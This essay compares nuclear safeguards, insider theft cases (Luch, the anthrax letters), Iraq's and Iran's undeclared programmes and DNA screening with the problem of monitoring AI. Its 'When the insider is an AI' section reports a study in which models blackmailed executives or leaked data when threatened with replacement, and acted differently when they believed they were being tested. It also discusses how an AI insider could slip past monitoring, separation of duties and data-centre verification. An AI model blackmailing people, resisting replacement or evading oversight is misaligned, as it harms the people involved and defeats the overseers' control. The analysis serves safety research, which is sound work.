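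In 2001, officials from BNFL and Euratom had told an IAEA conference that a faster method, near-real-time accounting, was "fully operational" at Thorp. After the leak, BNFL explained that its accounts were not designed to track material so quickly. Lyman called the earlier claim a bluff. A more charitable reading is that the liquid escaped on its way into the tank where the plant made its first measurement, so fast checks on the later stages could have been working well and still have shown nothing wrong. In that case BNFL was not bluffing, but the most advanced part of its system could not have detected the largest loss in the plant.

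### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

The standard reply is that inspectors do not depend on accounting alone. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats accounting as the fundamental measure and lists "containment and surveillance" as important complements. In practice this mostly means seals and cameras. Some reprocessing plants have cameras over the pools where spent fuel waits for treatment, and seals on tanks of plutonium solution to show whether anyone has drawn liquid off without permission.

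This reply has merit because a seal has no percentage error, so an intact one gives the same assurance about a tank holding 500 kg as about one holding 5 kg. But a working plant has to keep material moving. Kuperman and colleagues argue that seals and cameras cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks, and that they are no substitute for better accounts. Bonner and colleagues (four of the five worked at the IAEA) also describe the detection probability of cameras and remote radiation detectors as difficult to quantify. An inspector may therefore believe that cameras make diversion much riskier but be unable to claim the 90 or 95% detection probability that the IAEA set as its goal.

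Taking stock more often lowers E directly, because less plutonium passes through in each period. With a 1% error, E falls to 8 kg when about 243 kg passes through between stocktakes. At 7,500 kg a year, that would mean taking stock roughly every 12 days. Miller calculated that weekly stocktakes would be enough to detect the sudden loss of a single significant quantity.

But a full stocktake at a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment, so a plant that did one every week would never produce anything. Near-real-time accounting avoids this by estimating the contents of the equipment while the process runs. These estimates add an error that does not shrink as the accounting periods get shorter, because there is always material inside the plant to measure. One such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%, which alone would be 6 kg if the equipment it covered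 held 100 kg of plutonium.

Bonner and colleagues conclude that frequent material balances are very likely to detect a loss that occurs over hours or days. At a large plant, however, they find that measurement errors remain too big to give a high probability of detecting one significant quantity lost gradually over a year. They also simulated a small model plant that calculated its balance every month, and tried 13 statistical tests on the results. No test was best for every kind of loss. When they allowed for uncertainty about the size of the measurement errors, the most robust tests still detected one simulated loss at least 96% of the time. For a simpler test based on the running total, the detection probability could have been anywhere from 11 to 92%. An inspectorate can therefore overrate its checks if it has misjudged how accurate its instruments are.

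The Rokkasho plant was supposed to show what the best combination of these methods could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American policy institute whose experts toured the site that year, described its inspection systems as state-of-the-art and said it would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, recovering up to 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator had been planning its safeguards since the early 1990s. They made compromises over cost, such as having inspectors share a laboratory with the operator.

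Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at the plant, acknowledged in 2006 that the system would fall far short of the 8 kg goal even with an overall error of 0.7 or 0.8%. At Miller's throughput, errors of that size give an E of 173 to 197 kg. In a 2009 report she put the uncertainty at 80 kg, which is 1% of about 8,000 kg. Her figure is lower than Miller's 246 kg only because it is one standard deviation, while Miller's is 3.29 standard deviations. Because the uncertainty was so large, she wrote, the IAEA needed additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out on random visits at short notice. Kuperman and colleagues reported in 2014 that these measures were not yet in place.

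Nobody has been able to test the design at full scale, so its expected performance is still based on calculation. Japanese utilities hoped in 2004 to open Rokkasho in 2006, and by 2014 the date had moved to 2016. In August 2024 the owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Ltd, postponed completion again, to the financial year ending in March 2027. At the start of 2026 the plant had processed spent fuel only in trial runs.

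The people who designed Rokkasho's safeguards thought their success depended most on "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman concludes that even an excellent system would probably fail if the operator were hostile, which is the situation safeguards exist for. Monitoring an AI might be easier in one respect, because the company that owned a plant could be on the inspectors' side. Its managers would have their own reasons to want accurate accounts, as they already do to guard against theft by insiders. But they could not report a loss too small for their measurements to detect.

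### How throughput enlarges the undetectable amount

In the formula for E, the smallest detectable loss is proportional to throughput. A plant that handles 243 kg of plutonium between stocktakes, with a 1% error, can reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity. Although a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium whatever the plant's size, a plant with ten times the throughput and the same percentage error can reliably detect only losses of ten significant quantities or more.

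Better instruments help, but if a plant's throughput doubles, the percentage error must halve for the same loss to be detectable. Bonner and colleagues describe a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year with an error of 0.5%, half the usual figure. It still misses the goal, and Rokkasho is designed to handle about nine times as much. To detect a loss of 8 kg with one stocktake a year, Rokkasho would need an error of about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the 1% that Miller used. Lyman found that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was the same in 2001 as in 1990.

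Part of this problem doesn't arise for goods that come as separate items, such as computer chips, because an inspector can count them exactly and missing ones would show up as gaps in the records. But if a constant percentage of the records is wrong, the number of untraceable chips will still grow with the trade. This growth would matter most if a fixed number of chips were enough for an AI to do serious harm, since a loss of that size would become easier to miss as production grew. If the AI instead needed a fixed share of the world's computing power, perhaps because it had to compete with other AI systems, records with the same percentage error would be about as useful in a large industry as in a small one.

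## Insider theft of nuclear and biological material

A plant's fences, guards and locks keep out people without permission to enter, but they do little against an employee with a valid pass. An insider is a person or system with authorised access that uses it against the owner's purpose. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody at the plant had noticed anything missing, so they think insiders were probably responsible for those too.

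In its 2020 guide to insider threats, the IAEA explains that an insider may have access to the material, authority over other staff, and knowledge of the plant's protections. An outsider has to cross a boundary, which can set off an alarm, but an insider crosses it legitimately every day. Anyone watching therefore has to tell theft apart from the insider's ordinary work.

### Why the IAEA leaves theft to governments

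The IAEA's safeguards are a check on governments. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) quotes an early American policy statement on how they differ from a country's checks on its own plants. Within a country, officials presumed that managers and staff would follow national policy, so any theft would probably be small and involve only a few people. International inspectors have to consider that a whole state might divert material with the plant's help. They look for losses large enough for a bomb, which leaves national authorities to find smaller ones.

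Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA's time limits differ too, with a goal of one month for a sudden diversion and a year from the start of a gradual one. A thief who takes material slowly could finish well within that year.

The IAEA regards protection against theft as each state's own responsibility. It publishes advice that states may ignore, such as *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, which explains how a plant can use its records of nuclear material to catch thieves. Leaving this to states makes practical sense, because international inspectors cannot run background checks on a plant's staff or arrest them. But it also makes the quality of the defences depend on each country, and in Russia in 1992 they were poor.

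### The uranium theft at Luch

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. He had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job included weighing and accounting for highly enriched uranium. Between May and September 1992, he stole about 1.5 kg of it. In a 1996 Frontline interview, mistitled *Yuri Smirnov*, he said he did it because prices were rising much faster than his pay. He hoped to sell the uranium for at most $500, about two years' salary, and replace his 40-year-old refrigerator and his gas stove.

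The plant's accounts did not reveal the theft, because they allowed for some uranium to be lost in processing. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, written by Noelle Camp for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, puts this allowance at 3% of the plant's material and the amount Smirnov took at 1%. Camp considers the allowance unusually high.

A stricter plant whose accounts fully met the IAEA's goal might also have missed the theft. The stolen 1.5 kg of uranium was enriched to 90%, so it contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, roughly an eighteenth of the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg. Camp suggests that security staff should set much lower limits than safeguards inspectors do, since even a few grams could endanger the public if terrorists had them.

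The police found the uranium by accident. Smirnov was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer when he met some neighbours at the railway station. The police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from their workplace and arrested the whole group. They learned about the uranium only because Smirnov told them. Zaitseva and Steinhausler call the arrest "pure chance", which seems right, since the plant did not know that it had lost anything. Smirnov received three years' probation and later spoke publicly about nuclear security.

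Any list of cases leaves out thefts of this kind that nobody happened to discover, so the known thefts are a poor guide to how often insiders steal.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. No laboratory had reported any anthrax missing, and the first warning was a sick man in Florida. His diagnosis became public on 4 October, 16 days after the postmark on the earliest letters.

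The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters and had acted alone. Investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and looked at over 1,000 possible suspects. For a time they investigated Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. In 2007 new genetic tests led them to conclude that the spores descended from a single flask, which Ivins had created and maintained. They then cleared Hatfill, because he had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept the flask. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the evidence against him.

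The National Research Council independently reviewed the science at the FBI's request. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link to the flask "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations could have arisen independently, a possibility investigators had not explored thoroughly. Their collection of comparison samples was also flawed, partly because the instructions to laboratories were imprecise. The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty and did not assess the rest of the criminal evidence.

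The Justice Department replied that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins, and that science alone rarely solves a case. That is compatible with the committee's position, but the committee's doubts matter more than the department implied, because investigators used the genetic link to narrow a very long list of suspects to the few people with access to one flask.

### Why weighing does not work for living material

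According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), both the FBI and the committee thought the flask was not the immediate source of the spores in the letters. If the spores originally came from the flask, somebody had taken a sample and grown more.

A material balance works because plutonium does not multiply. If a thief has 8 kg, some plant is missing 8 kg, and a good enough measurement will detect the loss. But a bacterial population that doubles 30 times becomes about a billion times larger, so the amount outside a laboratory is almost no guide to how much left it. Laboratories also use up cultures and grow new ones all the time, so a changing total is normal.

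Even a tiny loss of living material can matter, and better weighing will not detect it. A laboratory therefore has to control who can handle a culture and record who did. Genetic tests may later help trace a culture to its source, but in the anthrax case that took about six years. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said in 2011 that newer sequencing methods could have strengthened or weakened the link to the flask. Faster tracing would help identify a culprit, but it would still begin after the release.

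### What the standard defences achieve

Bunn and Sagan drew their lessons from nuclear plants, banks, casinos, armies and intelligence agencies. They found that managers tend to see disloyalty as other organisations' problem. Screening new employees would not have stopped Smirnov, who began stealing after decades of honest work, and even a loyal employee may give in to threats. Adding guards does not easily solve the problem either, because in one database guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

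Colleagues often notice warning signs before an insider acts. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems at infrastructure organisations, 97% had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, and the organisations had ignored the signs. But the study included only people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. If many do, acting on every concern would produce many false alarms.

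Bunn and Sagan give an example of how too many false alarms can weaken security. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters set off several detectors but still reached the wall of a building at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. A new system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

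Some equipment is also less reliable than its users believe. Bunn and Sagan cite tests of 120 common types of seal, in which the testers defeated every type without being detected by the usual inspection. An intact seal is therefore weaker evidence against tampering than it appears. Bunn and Sagan recommend several layers of protection so that no single layer has to be perfect.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles sensitive material. According to the IAEA's guide, it works only if both can see the material and each other, and if both know enough to recognise an unauthorised act. The guide also recommends that managers rotate the teams, because long friendship can make a pair complacent. Smirnov worked with the uranium alone. Camp thinks that a second person, together with stronger physical security and a better security culture, would probably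 have exposed or prevented the theft.

Insiders can also steal in groups. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. They also report that in 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

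Separating duties makes it harder for one person to both take material and hide the loss. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* recommends that nobody should both handle nuclear material and update the records for it. Ideally the two jobs go to people from different departments, but Smirnov's job included both.

Frequent inventories shorten the time in which a loss can grow. Kikuchi proposes near-real-time accounting for security as well as for safeguards, with the plant divided into smaller accounting areas. Smaller areas make smaller losses detectable. By the formula for the smallest reliably detectable loss, an area with a 1% measurement error can handle about 46 kg between counts and still reveal a loss of 1.5 kg. A large plant has to divide its material among many areas to stay within that limit, and every extra area needs its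 own measurements and produces its own false alarms.

Repeated thefts also make a thief more likely to be caught, if the checks are independent. If an exit check has only a 5% chance of detecting each theft, the chance that it detects at least one of 20 is about 64%. Repetition does not help if a check cannot detect such small amounts at all, which was the problem with Luch's accounts.

Nobody has good figures for how much these defences reduce theft. According to the IAEA's guide, the effect of preventive measures is hard to quantify, though plants can often measure how likely they are to detect a theft and how quickly they respond. Bunn and Sagan add that realistic tests are very hard to arrange, because surprising armed guards could get someone killed, but a test that everybody expects doesn't show how they normally behave.

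### When the insider is an AI

An AI that ran a laboratory or factory would already have an insider's access, authority and knowledge. The IAEA's guide is about people, but it counts authorised remote access to a plant's computers as insider access. It warns that physical barriers may not slow someone with privileged access to those computers, who might affect equipment in several places at once. It therefore emphasises prevention and detection more than delay for computer systems.

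In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of AI agents as possible insider threats. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers ordinary business goals and access to email at invented companies. They then created a conflict, for example by having the company plan to replace the model. In at least some runs, models from every developer blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential information.

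The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models are also more than a year old, and none of them handled physical material. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested, which complicates any test of this kind. The problem Bunn and Sagan describe with guards who expect an exercise may also apply to AI.

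In the AISI test of July 2026, some agents acted against real people, but they were working on a hacking challenge. No one yet knows how often a model with a routine job in a laboratory would misuse its access.

Screening for malice could miss some dangerous insiders. Bunn and Sagan think that Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, probably wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and did not mean to kill anyone. They conclude that looking for disloyalty will not find people who do something terrible for what they consider a good reason. An AI might likewise misuse its access to pursue the goal its owner gave it.

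In some ways an owner can control an AI more strictly than an employer can control a person. Software can record every command the AI issues, limit it to one instrument, and withdraw its permissions within seconds. Engineers can also put a model through the same situation thousands of times, which no employer can do with a chemist. But somebody still has to understand the records and act on them, and the guards at Y-12 responded poorly even though they had plenty of alarms.

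The greater difficulty is that one model may do many jobs at once. Suppose each of two employees has a 1 in 100 chance of being willing to steal. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both are willing is 1 in 10,000. If two copies of one model replace them, each with the same 1 in 100 chance, the chance that both are willing could be as high as 1 in 100, because whatever makes one copy willing may also make the other willing. Copies given different instructions may behave differently, so the chance could be lower. But a company that used one model to run the equipment, order supplies and keep the stock records would get little of the protection that separating those duties is meant to provide.

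The laboratory could assign some of those posts to a model from another developer, or to people. The two-person rule requires each member of the pair to be able to recognise a wrong step by the other, but two models that learned from similar data may share faults, and a person may not follow the work well enough. Staff could at least count chemicals and metals themselves, using scales and records that the AI cannot alter. Counting living cultures would reveal very little, so the laboratory would have to decide in advance which ones the AI may handle at all.

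## Undeclared nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

Inspectors who check the accounts at a declared nuclear plant may notice if material is stolen. But if a government builds a second programme with its own supply of uranium, those accounts can balance for years because nothing has been taken from the declared plants. Iraq ran such a programme in the 1980s. Iran started building two enrichment plants before it told the IAEA about them, and since June 2025 inspectors have also lost track of uranium that Iran had declared.

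Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the fuel in Iran's power reactor is 4.5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

### Iraq's second programme

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Before 1991, inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors. They found the fuel that Iraq had declared, but had no routine access to other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment.

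After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept searches anywhere in the country. Within a few months, inspectors uncovered a programme with thousands of staff and several large sites. Iraqi soldiers once fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but the safeguards system had "largely missed" the programme (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*).

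Most of Iraq's uranium enrichment work used electromagnetic separation, which the United States had relied on during the Second World War and then dropped because it was slow and used a huge amount of electricity. Foreign analysts expected a country in Iraq's position to choose centrifuges, which enrich uranium far more cheaply. Iraq had a centrifuge project too, so people watching for one did find some of what they were looking for.

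The older method was described in published histories, and everyone in the field knew that it worked. Analysts wrongly assumed that its cost would deter any government from using it, but Iraq had oil money and was willing to waste a lot of it.

### What inspectors gained after Iraq

The 1997 Additional Protocol extends what a state must declare to include uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can often visit at a day's notice. Under these rules, they could have asked to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

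The protocol is designed to find hidden programmes, but states choose whether to accept it, so it is weakest in a country that has stopped cooperating. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only for limited periods, the last ending in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, states that until Iran applies the protocol the agency cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities".

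Environmental sampling lets inspectors check a place without relying on what its owner tells them. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether somebody has enriched the uranium. This would have helped in Iraq, because sampling can reveal enrichment by any method, so inspectors would not have had to guess the method first.

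A uranium particle does not show how much material there was or how it arrived. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, the site of Iran's first large enrichment plant. Iran said the particles had come from abroad on second-hand equipment, and two years later the IAEA concluded that the evidence mostly supported this. The agency is still investigating uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites, as ABC News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That investigation began in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The samples showed that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but seven years later the agency still cannot say where all of the material is.

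The IAEA now buys commercial satellite images, which can be taken without anyone's permission. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency also saw activity at the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, but said that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities", according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Both sets of images gave inspectors a good reason to ask for a visit, but Iran refused.

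Trade data can expose a purchase that the buyer didn't declare, because the seller has records too. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which states send the IAEA extra information about exports, imports and shipping routes, sometimes monthly or quarterly. The agency also runs a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software searches for these by keyword twice a day and ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the results by hand.

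Krawec credits the system's success to comparing these sources. That seems right for detection, because a state that wants to hide a plant has to worry about its suppliers, its dust, its buildings and its scientists' publications all at once. But when the sources don't match the state's declaration, inspectors usually have to visit the site, and that again depends on the state's cooperation.

### Natanz, Fordow and a plant without an address

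Inspectors did not discover either of Iran's best-known enrichment plants by checking the nuclear material it had declared. An exiled opposition group revealed the Natanz site in August 2002, and the IAEA first visited it in February 2003. Iran told the agency about Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, in September 2009. A few days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had known about it for some time.

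Part of the dispute was about when a state must declare a new plant. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state normally had to submit the plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. Iran could therefore argue in 2002 that it did not yet have to declare Natanz. A stricter rule requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 but later said that it had withdrawn, and it made the same argument about Fordow. The IAEA considered the stricter rule still binding. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the rule, and the IAEA describes Iran as the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply it.

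A similar problem arose with a third plant. On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan. In November 2026 the agency still did not know its exact location, its condition or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors therefore have nothing to check Iran's declaration against.

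### The enriched uranium since June 2025

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, has warned that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

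The accounting was good. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Those 8 kg would contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The plutonium plants in Japan and Britain had far larger gaps in their accounts, even though their owners cooperated.

But the figure of 440.9 kg describes the stock on a single day. Inspectors normally rely on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken series of visits, seals and camera recordings that lets them assume the material they last measured is still there. The strikes and Iran's refusal of access broke that series. The IAEA said in June 2026 that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Some of it may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some. News reports still give the 440.9 kg figure,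 although nobody outside Iran has been able to check it since the war.

Inspectors left Iran at the end of June 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for their return. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for reports on the uranium. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026.

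Since then inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station, in early June and again in mid-September. It was the only site they inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, and by then Iran's stock had gone unchecked for 17 months.

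Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further attacks, and that it will resume its obligations when conditions allow. It also worries that information about its programme could leak from the agency. These concerns are not absurd for a country whose nuclear sites have been attacked twice, and Grossi himself has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical or safety reason now prevents a visit. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), stresses the agency's finding that it cannot verify that Iran has diverted no nuclear material.

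On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, about 15 months after its original finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls a response unlikely because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any action by the Council.

Detection partly worked. Before the war, inspectors measured nearly all of the 60% uranium and told governments about it. The strikes then badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but they also ended the access inspectors needed to keep measuring. An inventory of AI chips would go out of date in the same way if inspectors lost access to the data centres, and chips are much easier to move than a building full of centrifuges.

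### Hidden data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check one another's large AI projects, meaning those that run thousands of advanced chips for months. Governments would need to confirm that declared work followed the rules. They would also face the completeness problem of confirming that nobody did undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

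They propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, with the others as backups. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

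A device attached to a chip can report only on that chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on such devices, acknowledges this limit. If governments fitted the devices only to selected data centres, they would learn nothing about ordinary data centres elsewhere or about "wholly secret facilities". Inspectors would have better instruments than they had at Tuwaitha, but still only in declared buildings.

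The whole comparison with nuclear material is also open to the objection that a computation leaves nothing like the particles that let a laboratory identify enriched uranium. The same chips drawing the same power could be training a dangerous model or designing a drug. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) accept much of this in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They say governments cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing from outside, and they rate rules on data centre computations as unverifiable today. They think such rules could become verifiable with about five years of serious effort.

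They reply that the infrastructure is much easier to see than the computation. A government can follow another country's investment in computing and power supplies without its cooperation, and the owner of a known data centre can then help to show what the chips are doing. This is a reasonable answer for very large sites, but a weaker one for smaller sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites too. An image of a data centre, like an image of trucks outside a tunnel, shows that something is going on but not what.

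Both groups are concerned with governments that cheat. If an AI misused the declared data centre where it already runs, the most relevant of Baker and colleagues' checks would be the one that accounts for all the computing in known data centres. Their interviews and whistleblower programmes would help less, because staff can report only what they know. An AI that worked alone would have no human accomplices, though if it hired people, some of them might report it.

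### Routes missing from the list

Lists of controlled equipment and sets of search terms both reflect the routes to a weapon that their compilers considered likely. In Iraq, the missing route was one that an earlier generation of engineers had put into practice, which makes the failure more worrying than if Iraq had invented something new. If experts could overlook a known method because it seemed wasteful, they would probably do worse with one that nobody had tried. An AI might also disagree with a human planner about which methods are too wasteful to use. A route that took ten times as much tedious work might put off a human team but not a system that could run thousands of copies of itself.

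One remedy is to keep revising the list. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a limit on the computing power used to train a model. They expect better algorithms to make any fixed limit obsolete, so they would have experts lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less computing. That could work for steady progress along a known route if the experts got to see the new model, but it would not alert them to a different route.

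Revisions also tend to come late. Allison and Herzog point out that the big improvements in nuclear detection followed crises. The Additional Protocol came after Iraq, and better analysis of trade and shipping data came after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. They worry that AI will help would-be weapon makers continuously while inspectors improve only in jumps. In their model, the ability to hide a programme starts at 20 and the ability to detect one at 50, so hiding would overtake detection if it tripled before the next jump. They chose those numbers for illustration, so the model cannot be used to predict whether or when this will happen. They also cite a more optimistic view that states may struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before.

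It may be better to watch for something that every route has in common. Every way of making a uranium bomb involves enriched uranium, so environmental sampling can work without a list of methods. The ways an AI could act in the physical world have no such common product. A system that assembled a fleet of robots and one that ordered biological materials might leave no common evidence except their use of computing and money, both of which have many innocent uses.

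People can also notice activity that no monitoring list covers. A defector helped to expose Iraq's enrichment programme in 1991, and an opposition group revealed Iran's Natanz site to the public. Neither source had to predict which method the government would use. But inspectors cannot control when a tip arrives, and by the time these two did, Iraq had already begun enriching uranium and construction at Natanz was well under way.

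## DNA synthesis screening

To fill an order, a company that makes synthetic DNA has to read the customer's design, which spells out the product letter by letter, whereas a firm that sells pumps or steel usually can't tell what the buyer will build. The DNA order also comes with a name and address. For about twenty years, some DNA companies have used the design and the customer's details to look for orders that could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. In November 2026 the United States announced that it would make such checks a condition of federal research money.

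### What the companies sell

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides. A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a file listing the nucleotides in order, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, while pieces as long as a gene take about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by EBRC, an American research consortium. Drug companies, universities and contract laboratories buy most synthetic DNA, for work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests.

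*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as "the point at which a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material". Before synthesis, a design is only a file, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes the strongest claims for this chokepoint. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. They and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible chokepoints in making a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. They argue that nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA, and that a DNA sequence reveals far more about a buyer's purpose than an order for petri dishes does. Gene-length DNA is also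 hard to make at home.

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, few enough to license but far more than the handful of plants that separate plutonium. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) counts more than 700 known suppliers of all kinds and reports that only a small fraction have screening that an outsider can identify.

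Dangerous pathogens can also come from existing live stocks, which the IFP paper describes as a comparably important chokepoint. The anthrax case suggests that someone who already has access to a living culture may not need to order anything.

### How a supplier checks an order

Sequence screening compares an order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, treats them as the two main parts of the system. A vaccine laboratory may have a legitimate reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a supplier often can't judge a sequence without knowing who ordered it.

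*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the procedure that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, adopted in 2009. The customer gives an institution, an address and contact details, and the company checks the name against government lists. Software then compares the sequence, and the proteins the DNA could produce, with a database of regulated pathogens and with much larger public databases. The larger databases matter because harmless and dangerous organisms have many genes in common. American guidance from 2010 advised suppliers to investigate an order if the closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin and no harmless organism matched equally well.

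When the software flags an order, a human expert can accept it, refuse it, or accept it after further checks on the customer. The company may ask what the DNA is for and whether that fits the customer's work. If it is still worried, the guidance advises it to contact the FBI. IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years.

Customers may not want anyone else to see their designs, which can be trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. The encryption also prevents anyone from using the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences.

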